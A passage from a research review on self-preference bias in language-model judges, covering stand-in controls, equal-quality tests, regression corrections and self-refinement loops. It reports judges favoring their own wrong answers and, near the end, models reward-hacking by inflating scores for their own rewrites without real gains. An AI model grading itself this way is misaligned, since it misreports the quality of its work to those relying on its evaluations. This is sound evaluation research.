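Judges that do read the text also share mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at programming tests that all their models' programs had failed, so any "pass" verdict was an error. Judges from five model families agreed more often than chance would predict on which of these failures to pass.

The choice of opponent also affects the harmful rate. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer in every pair with Llama 3.2 1B, but in only 21% of pairs with GPT-4o. A fixed fondness for its own text would not produce so large a difference. A very small model often gets a multiple-choice question right by luck, with a poor explanation or none, while a good explanation from GPT-4o may persuade the judge that it was wrong. (The questions also differ, since each opponent solves different ones.)

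### Splitting the bias into two errors

Roytburg and colleagues set out to measure how much of the harmful rate comes from error of this kind. They define bias in much the same way as Chen, Wang and colleagues:

bias = share chosen − share better

The judge can pick its own answer when it is better or when it is worse. Let "accuracy" be the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is the better one, and let the "deserved rate" be how often the judge picks its own answer in those pairs. Then

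share chosen = accuracy × deserved rate + (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate

and subtracting the accuracy gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate − accuracy × (1 − deserved rate)

The first term is the unearned credit that the judge gives its own work, and the second is the merit in that work that it misses.

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its answers with another model's. Its answer is better in 60 pairs, and it picks its own in 54 of them. Its answer is worse in the other 40, and it picks its own in 20 of them. It therefore picks its own answer 74 times when that answer is better only 60 times, so the bias is 14 percentage points. The formula gives the same result by subtracting the 6 points for better answers it rejected from the 20 points for worse answers it picked.

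The two terms can cancel out. If the judge had picked itself in only 40 of the 60 pairs where it was better, it would have picked itself 60 times in total and its bias would be zero, even though it still picked itself in half of the pairs where it was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on the harmful rate, which they note Chen, Wei and colleagues also measured.

(The deserved rate in this formula differs from the 97% reported for Qwen2.5-72B. In the example, the judge picks 54 of its 60 better answers, a deserved rate of 90%. But only 54 of the 74 answers it picked were better, so the share of its self-preference that was deserved is 73%.)

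The harmful rate has a weakness too, because a high rate could come from favoritism, from guessing, or from plain error about the correct answer. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer in 30 of the 60 pairs where that answer is better and 20 of the 40 where it is worse. Its bias would be −10 points, so it would underrate its own answers, but its harmful rate would be 50%, the same as that of the judge in the example.

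### The stand-in control

To isolate the effect of authorship, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's bad answer with someone else's. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Find an answer by another model that was also worse than that reference answer. This is the stand-in.
3. Have the judge compare the stand-in with the reference answer, again in both orders.
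4. Subtract the judge's probability of picking the stand-in from its probability of picking its own answer.

The average difference over all such questions is the excess that authorship might explain. If a question has several stand-ins, the researchers average over them. They then use a paired t-test, which compares the two probabilities question by question, to check whether the excess is larger than expected by chance.

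In the example with 100 pairs, the judge picked its own answer in 20 of the 40 pairs where that answer was worse. Suppose it also picks the stand-in in 18 of those 40 pairs. The harmful rate is 50% and the stand-in rate is 45%, so authorship can explain only 5 of the 50 percentage points, and the judge would have made most of the same mistakes without seeing its own answers.

The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng, for a total of 37,448 pairs. On average, the judge's general tendency to err explained about 90% of the harmful self-preference. These are some of the results:

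| Judge and test | Picks own worse answer | Picks stand-in | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, everyday requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

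The 90% figure probably slightly understates the problem. It matches the plain average reduction across 50 of the 54 combinations of judge and test in the paper's main table, excluding the four on summaries. This average counts a negative excess as a reduction of more than 100%, so the weak judges that preferred the stand-ins offset some of the favoritism of the others. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. For the two largest models on MMLU, the reductions were only 64% and 69%. The excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations, and zero or negative in 21.

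Some figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its main table. For Llama 3.1 8B on everyday requests, the text reports a fall from 49% to 3.2%, but the table shows a fall from 39.1% to 6.8%.

The remaining excess is concentrated in the larger models. On MMLU, it rises steadily with size across the five Qwen models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The Llama models show the same trend, with −12.6 points at 3 billion, 0.3 at 8 billion, and 7.3 and 23.3 for the two 70-billion versions. On math, most of the excess disappears.

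The control also changes which judges look worst. On the Python exercises, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates (25.8%) but the highest excess (10.3 points).

The most surprising result came from re-running the summarization experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were better. When GPT-5 rated GPT-4's own summary as the worse one, GPT-4 picked that summary about half the time, but it picked an equally low-rated stand-in about two thirds of the time. GPT-4 therefore showed no sign of unfairly favoring its own work on these summaries. The re-run does not affect the original experiment's other main finding, that training a model to recognize its own text also raised its preference for that text.

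### Are the stand-ins a fair match?

The control works only if a stand-in is as bad as the answer it replaces, but the method guarantees only that both lost to the same reference answer, and one may have lost by much more than the other. GPT-4's stand-ins were summaries by Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models than GPT-4. If their summaries were better than GPT-4's, though still worse than the reference, GPT-4 would have been right to prefer them, and the negative excess could hide some favoritism. The samples were also small, with 59 summaries from CNN and 104 from XSUM.

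With strong judges, the mismatch may work in the other direction. Pombal and colleagues found that the more programming tests a model passes, the harder its remaining failures are for judges to spot (correlation −0.71 between the pass rate and the judges' accuracy on the failures). A strong judge's stand-ins will often come from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to see. The judge would then reject the stand-ins more often than its own answers, even if authorship had no effect on its judgments. The opposite would happen with weak judges, because their stand-ins would be more convincing than their own answers. Mismatched stand-ins alone could therefore produce an excess that is negative for small models and rises with size, as it does on MMLU.

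Roytburg and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They compared how often each judge's answers won against the reference models with how often its stand-ins' answers did, and found a correlation of 0.85. So stronger judges did tend to get stronger stand-ins. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family made little difference. They also tried two stricter rules for choosing stand-ins. One accepted only stand-ins with the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. For the three judges with the clearest excess, the averages over math, factual questions and code were as follows, in points:

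| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Error explains most of the harmful rate whichever rule the researchers use, but the size of the remainder depends heavily on the rule, so their conclusion that the results hold under every rule applies only to the broad finding. With the two closest models as stand-ins, the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, and only Qwen2.5-72B's excess is more than twice its standard error. Some of what looked like favoritism in the other two models may have been a difference in ability.

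The results for stand-ins with the same wrong answer are harder to explain as plain error. A judge that mistakes B for the correct answer should rate another model's argument for B about as highly as its own, but all three judges still favored their own version by 8 to 13 points. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, the stronger judges were swayed by arguments they had written themselves, even for an option they had originally rejected. This suggests that judges may prefer familiar reasoning, which would not require them to identify who wrote the answer.

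Newer models may have a larger excess. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly models from 2024, while Pombal and colleagues included GPT-5, which wrongly passed its own failed programming tests about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. For a fairer comparison, Pombal and colleagues also looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own programs 7.1 times as often as those of GPT-OSS-120B, 5.5 times as often as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 times as often as those of Qwen3 235B. They also sorted programs into four groups by how hard they were to judge. The factor was between 7 and 15 in three groups, and in the easiest group GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

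These factors are large, but they come from few programs. GPT-5 failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, and the paired comparisons used between 209 and 247 tests each. Several tests often check the same program, so one misjudged program can add many wrong verdicts. The paper's error ranges are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if each test were independent. Two programs can also fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its program, it may misread the problem again as a judge and accept its own error, yet notice a different error in another model's program.

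Roytburg and colleagues offer one more argument against favoritism, based on how uncertain the judges were. They computed the entropy of each vote,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the judge's probability of picking a given answer. Entropy is 1 when the judge is split evenly and 0 when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own bad answers were about equally uncertain about the stand-ins (a correlation of 0.85), which the researchers take as a sign that authorship did not drive the verdicts. This is weak evidence, because entropy ignores direction. A judge that picks its own answer with a probability of 80% and the stand-in with a probability of 20% has the same entropy in both cases, though it strongly favors itself.

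### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

If most harmful choices are errors, a judge that thinks before it decides should make fewer of them. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared three settings: an immediate verdict, a verdict after a short step-by-step explanation, and a verdict by a model trained to reason at length. The short explanations mostly ran to between 100 and 500 tokens (fragments of text), and the long ones to between 400 and 1,500. Harmful rates fell in every case, though by very different amounts:

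| Judge and test | Immediate verdict | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP+ | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |

The researchers suggest that reasoning helps most on tasks that require it. A judge can find a slip in a calculation by working through it again, but reasoning cannot supply a fact the judge never learned. The last column does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the long-reasoning judges were different models. They had the same architecture, but their developer, DeepSeek, had trained them further on the output of its R1 model. They also judged their own answers, which contained different mistakes.

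*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a judge with its thinking mode on was less easily misled by the order of the answers, their length, or a claim about what most people preferred. The study did not test whether the judge favored its own text.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of short reasoning with their stand-in control and found no consistent benefit. This table shows each judge's excess in points, first with an immediate verdict and then with reasoning:

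| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

On MMLU, the harmful rate rose for four of the five judges, but the excess fell for all five. With reasoning, these judges picked wrong answers more often, but it mattered less whether the wrong answer was their own. The researchers describe these results as a rise in self-preference, which fits the harmful rate but not the excess. On math, the excess rose for three judges, although Chen, Wei and colleagues saw some of the greatest improvements there.

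The samples make it hard to say which of these changes are real. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, the researchers had 58 wrong answers without reasoning and 591 with it, so the two figures come from largely different questions. The two teams also report different harmful rates for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 with reasoning, 19.3% for Chen, Wei and colleagues and 46.6% for Roytburg and colleagues. Ties may account for part of the gap, because Chen, Wei and colleagues do not count them as harmful choices. If reasoning led the judge to call more ties, its harmful rate would fall even if it did not pick the correct answer more often.

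Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two newer models that checked whether texts followed simple instructions. GPT-5 passed its own failing texts 1.71 times as often as those of unrelated models at low effort, 1.48 times at medium effort and 1.60 times at high effort. The error ranges are wide enough to include both no favoritism and twice as much. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 0.98 at the default setting and about 1.6 at all three set levels of effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The ratio can rise without a judge becoming more lenient toward itself if reasoning reduces both kinds of error but removes a larger share of its errors about other models' texts than about its own.

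Reasoning therefore seems worth using where the judge can check the work, as in math and code, because it can reduce wrong verdicts. The evidence that it reduces favoritism is much weaker, and it may even add another source of self-preference. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), researchers stopped Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning, recorded its answer, and let it continue to a final answer. When the two answers differed, they asked the model to choose between them, with the answers unlabeled and their order balanced. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time and rarely chose the earlier answer even when that answer was correct.

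## Twenty models compared on answers of equal quality

Everyday requests have no answer key, so researchers can instead compare only answers that are equally good. A fair judge would have no reason to pick its own answer more often than the other model's. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*.

### How the test works

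Each model answered the same 100 requests. Two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The average of these scores was used as the measure of each answer's quality. The scoring cost $77.81, and the researchers estimate that human annotators would have cost at least $5,000.

Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their quality scores differed by at most 0.25 points, the smallest step on the scale. When asked how to clean a showerhead, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

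Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, seeing every pair in both orders. It also judged pairs by two other models, in which the researchers designated one answer in advance as the target. The bias score is the difference between two rates:

bias = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of other pairs where it picks the target in both orders

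The second rate is a baseline for how consistent the judge's choices are in general. A judge with a strong preference, such as for long answers, will often pick the same answer in both orders, regardless of who wrote it. Suppose it does so in 80% of pairs but doesn't favor its own text. It should then pick its own answer in about 40% of pairs and the target in about 40%, so its bias is zero. Subtracting the second rate therefore removes the effect of preferences that apply equally to the judge's text and to everyone else's.

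Yang and colleagues' method only partly separates self-preference from general stylistic preferences, although they say it isolates self-preference. It does not remove the effect of a preference that the judge's own answers satisfy better than other models' answers do. Suppose a judge always prefers answers with bulleted lists and chooses evenly when both answers have one. If all of its own answers contain lists and half of the other models' do, it will pick its own in 75% of pairs. The baseline will be only 50%, because the target is no more likely to contain a list than the answer beside it. The method will then assign the judge a bias of 0.25, even though the judge favors lists equally whoever wrote them.

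### Competent judges with opposite biases

Eight models favored themselves, nine favored the other models, and three had scores too close to zero to tell. The table shows ten of the twenty. Its last column comes from a separate check of basic competence, in which each judge saw 100 pairs of answers whose quality differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | Picks itself in both orders | Baseline | Bias | Picks the clearly better answer |
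|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +0.090 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −0.102 | 51% |
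| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

The extreme results do not depend on the exact definition of equal quality. When the researchers used only pairs with identical scores, LongCat's bias was 0.336 and Claude's was −0.214. When they allowed differences of up to 0.75 points, the figures were 0.266 and −0.196.

Thirteen of the 20 models picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, which the researchers set as the minimum for a competent judge. Six of these had a bias above 0.08, four had one below −0.08, and only three fell in between. The average quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias. Choosing a strong model therefore does not ensure a fair judge, nor does upgrading a model that was fair before. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was close to neutral, but the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-highest bias of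 all.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models often have larger biases, but their competence check cannot show this because the 13 competent judges all scored between 81% and 87% on 100 pairs each. Differences that small could easily be chance.

### How far to trust the scores

The method depends on the two outside judges, which agreed only moderately. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.658, and their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference allowed between "equal" answers. The researchers also chose 1,000 answers with close scores and had three human experts sort them into groups of equal quality. The experts' groups agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs, a good result for such hard cases, but still disagreed on about one in five.

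Errors in the scores can look like bias. If a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer receive the same score, the strong model's is probably a little better, because its score is more likely to be too low and the weak model's too high. The strong model would then be right to prefer its own answer. This may have raised the measured bias of LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose answers scored well on average, and lowered that of the older Llama models. It does not explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote high-scoring answers but rejected them.

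A bias shared by the outside judges could explain Claude's result. If GPT-5 and Gemini both overrate Claude's style, rival answers with the same score are actually better, and Claude is right to choose them. The researchers tried to keep the outside judges from scoring models in their own families, but they included two Gemma models, which, like Gemini, come from Google. If Gemini overrated the Gemma models' answers, those models' real bias is higher than reported.

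Scores near zero also need careful interpretation. Llama 3.2 3B has the most neutral score, but only because it almost never made the same choice in both orders. An inconsistent judge has a low baseline, and its bias can never fall below minus that baseline. Kimi-K2-Thinking's bias of −0.102 is closer to zero than Claude's −0.229, but it is near the lowest value possible with Kimi's baseline of 10.8%, which is −0.108.

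The competence check screens out both of these models, but its result for GLM-4.5-Air is odd. GLM-4.5-Air picked the clearly better answer only 52% of the time, close to guessing. Its baseline of 41.5% implies that it made the same choice in both orders on about 83% of the equal pairs, since by the paper's definition the target should win half of the firm choices. It is hard to see why a judge would be so consistent on close pairs and so poor on obvious ones, so the recorded verdicts may contain an error.

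### Correcting for quality with human scores or a consensus

Instead of looking for equally good answers, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each of several factors. They had nine models answer 596 questions and summarization tasks. Three trained people and all nine models then scored each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness. In simplified form, their equation is

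judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own

where a reflects how lenient the judge is, b how closely it follows the human scores, and "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it did not. The self-preference bias is g. In the researchers' illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, so an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge that wrote it and 0.40 if another model wrote it. The full equation also allows for differences between the six qualities and for favoritism toward the judge's family.

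The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored themselves, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The biases were small, about 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also small, so a bias of that size could change which of the two scores higher.

This method can use every answer, and it adjusts for strict and lenient judges. But it assumes that people and judges otherwise have the same tastes. If a judge values a certain style more than people do, and also writes in that style, the equation counts the difference as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues ruled out a taste for length, since adding the length of the answers to the equation barely changed the results. They acknowledge that errors in the human scores can also inflate the estimated bias, but the results were similar when they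 replaced those scores with scores by models from other families.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their correction without human scores. Ten models judged pairs of answers, including their own, and the researchers turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a player gains points for a win, and more for beating a stronger opponent. On 100 open-ended questions, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it.

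The researchers then trained a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict counts. The network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same question, and learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ratings. On questions it had not been trained on, it narrowed the range to between −15% and +4%. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

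A simpler method, averaging all ten judges' ratings, did even better, with a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings. The network is therefore most useful when a developer can use only one judge. Agreement between judges is a poor goal in itself. When the researchers removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below where it had started. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, their average will contain it too.

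### Models that mark themselves down

All three methods found models that underrate their own work, but part of this could come from how researchers measure it. On medical questions, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. Terra is probably a strict grader that is even stricter with its rivals. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a weaker version of this pattern. A model that gives its own work low scores is therefore not necessarily biased against itself.

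Strictness cannot explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the test by Yang and colleagues, because a judge that must choose between two answers cannot be strict with both. It also doesn't easily explain the result for Llama 3 8B, because the regression adjusts for strictness. Llama 3 8B was hardest on its own answers when scoring faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to the information it was given. The human raters saw almost no difference between the models on this quality.

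The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Pombal and colleagues had models check medical chat answers against yes-or-no criteria, using the majority verdict of five models as the reference. When answers failed a criterion, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own 0.71 times as often as those of unrelated models. On computer code, the ratio was 1.34. Similarly, Llama 3.3 70B marked down its own answers to everyday requests in the test by Yang and colleagues, but favored its own wrong answers to factual questions under Roytburg and colleagues' stand-in control.

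For GPT-4o, the direction depends on the study. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that it favored itself relative to human scores. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on a set of harder questions, its answers won 42% of comparisons on average but only 26% when it was the judge, which the researchers report as a bias of −38%. The questions were different, but both results could also be right if the other judges overrated GPT-4o's answers even more than it did. (In the same experiment, GLM-4-flash had a bias of +90%. Its win rate rose from 18% to 34%, so it was off by the same 16 percentage points as GPT-4o, and the percentage looks larger only because its average win rate was so low.)

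Nobody has established why some models underrate themselves. Yang and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcorrects. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suspect that judges learned from some of their training data to prefer text by people or by a stronger model, which would counteract a natural tendency to favor themselves. They could not test this because they did not have access to the training data.

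### Judging one dimension at a time

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference with a new prompt that had the judge pick the better answer on each of the five dimensions before making its final choice. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression, but should matter less when the judge is comparing something specific, such as accuracy.

They tested the prompt on LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma models, all of which favored their own answers. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at picking clearly better answers. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three models' biases fell by less than a fifth on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes slightly increased it.

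The judges also may not have decided each dimension separately. The paper describes the final verdict as a majority vote over the five dimensions, but the published prompt asks for an overall decision and allows the judge to output only a single letter. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, they had no separate verdicts to count.

Other experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit from splitting the judgment into separate criteria. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria from their prompt, judges placed their own answers 1.26 positions too high on average, compared with 1.22 with the criteria. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when judges checked answers against a list of criteria than when they compared two answers directly. But checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking the whole list at once, perhaps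 because a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse a failure in its own answer.

Yang and colleagues did not test their prompt on any model that marks itself down, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The prompt might bring Claude closer to neutral, or it might make every judge less likely to choose its own answer, which would worsen Claude's bias.

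## Repeated self-correction without training

Self-refinement, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, can run for several rounds without training. Because the weights stay fixed, one round can affect the next only through the text in the prompt. Two experiments from 2024 compared the scores that models gave their own work over repeated rounds with its actual quality.

### Ten rounds of translation

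*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B on three tasks. The models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, wrote texts that had to contain about 30 given words, and solved competition math problems. Each model scored its own rewrites, and the program kept a rewrite only if it scored higher than the previous version. The prompts included only the latest text and feedback.

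For translations, the model listed the errors it found. Each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, so scores ran from 0 (perfect) down to a minimum of −25. The researchers mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one, and converted its results to the same scale. They then computed two statistics. The first is the average amount by which the model overrates its own text:

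bias = average of (model's score − true score)

A bias of zero can hide large errors that cancel out, so the second statistic, distance skewness, measures how lopsided the errors are:

skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

Here each x is the model's score minus the true score for one text, and the sums run over all ordered pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself. Skewness is 0 if the errors are symmetrical around zero, and 1 if the model overrates every text by the same amount. If a model underrates one text by 10 points and overrates two others by 5 each, its bias is 0 but its skewness is 0.25.

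For three of the models, a graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first rewrite and 50 from after the tenth:

| Model | Own score | Human score | Bias | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 | 0.452 → 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 | 0.803 → 0.885 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 | 0.455 → 0.766 |

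After ten rounds, all three models rated their translations as almost perfect, although the human scores had barely changed. GPT-3.5's bias rose the least because its own scores were already near the maximum at the start. (Gemini's starting bias should be about 8.4 according to its two scores, and the paper's appendix gives its starting skewness as 0.355.)

In one example, the correct translation was about 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two rewrites, the translation read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes." GPT-4 gave this version a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

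Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, but unlike the stand-in control, their statistic does not separate favoritism from error. The loop would also raise the bias of a judge with no favoritism, because it keeps a rewrite only if its score goes up and so tends to keep those that the judge overrates by chance. Choosing the best of many samples by a judge's score has a similar effect.

The other two tasks also suggest that error plays a large part. On the word task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every word rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round and then leveled off, while its bias rose sharply. GPT-4 started at about 40% and had the higher bias in the early rounds, which the researchers attribute to a few missing words being harder to notice than many. On math, the bias rose even when the model did not evaluate its own solution and the program instead compared it with the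 most common answer among ten new attempts.

### More fluent, but no more accurate

Over successive rounds, the rewriting made the Yoruba translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to UniEval, an automatic measure of writing quality, but it did not make them more accurate.

There seems to be no exact replication with current models. The closest is a study of literary translation by Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, in which nine models revised their translations up to four times. Professional translators rated the work of four of the models on scales from 0 to 100. These are the changes after the models revised with a simple request for a better version:

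| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |

Overall quality rose, unlike in the earlier experiment, but accuracy improved only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were by far the worst of the four models'. The newer models also had an easier task because they translated between widely used languages such as English, German and Chinese. Literary text also gives them more room to improve the style. Tan and colleagues did not track the scores the models gave their own work, so their study does not show whether current models still inflate those scores.

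When the models had to list the errors in a translation before revising it, all four improved less overall, though the difference was slight for GPT-5.2 (5.5 points instead of 5.6). DeepSeek-V3's gain fell from 7.8 points to 1.7. The errors the models listed also had little in common with those a separate judge found.

The researchers measured the probability DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its own translations. After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, each fragment of text was on average about 6% more probable when the model was given only the translation, but about 16% less probable when it was also given the source text. The revisions had made the text more typical of the model's own prose but, by the model's estimate, a less likely translation of the source. If judges favor familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues argue, such revisions could raise the score a model gives its own work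 without making that work more accurate.

Xu and colleagues tested something similar by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations by a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated these translations at first. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, yet the bias of all three models rose. This could mean the models prefer their own style, but a judge that gives similar scores to good and bad translations would show the same rise whenever quality falls.

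### Outside feedback and larger models

Feedback from another source may help a model that cannot find its own mistakes. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's criticism with feedback from InstructScore, a program that marks the location, type and severity of each error without correcting it. Over five rounds, the translations of all three models improved, and the bias was lower than with self-criticism. In the example about the mice, GPT-4's second rewrite was almost correct, with a human score of −1. These results are a best case because InstructScore was given the human translation, which a developer would not normally have.

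Larger models were also less prone to the inflation. The bias of Llama 2 70B leveled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept rising.

Newer models still depend heavily on outside feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems, with up to five attempts at each. GPT-4.1 checked the answers against about ten criteria per problem, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 18.7% to 20.8%. When the prompt listed the criteria it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

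Telling a model exactly what the grader checks for makes the task much easier, so the 98.4% is not a realistic estimate of what outside feedback can achieve. But the experiment shows that the models could usually correct their answers once they knew what was missing. When the researchers revealed only half of the missed criteria, the models met those but made little progress on the rest.

A loop can also fail because the model accepts its own answer too soon. *ATLAS* (2026) let the model stop once it judged its answer correct, and on most questions the model stopped after a single review.

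Long self-correction loops can improve the output when each round brings in new information. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised 30 research papers in response to an AI reviewer, and it could search the literature and run experiments between drafts. The average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Choosing the best revision by the reviewer's score inflates this gain somewhat, but a second AI reviewer found the same upward trend.

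### When the judge can see the earlier rounds

In the translation loop, the model saw only its latest draft. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) also put earlier rounds in the prompt. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 was both judge and author in one set of runs, with separate instructions for each role, and GPT-4 was both in a second set. In each of five rounds, the judge gave feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote the essay. The judge and author were each shown either one or three earlier rounds, giving four combinations. Three people then scored every version using the judge's rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same run.

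GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. The human raters saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Improvement in depth, detail and style stopped after the first rewrite or later reversed. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores for its later versions were rising.

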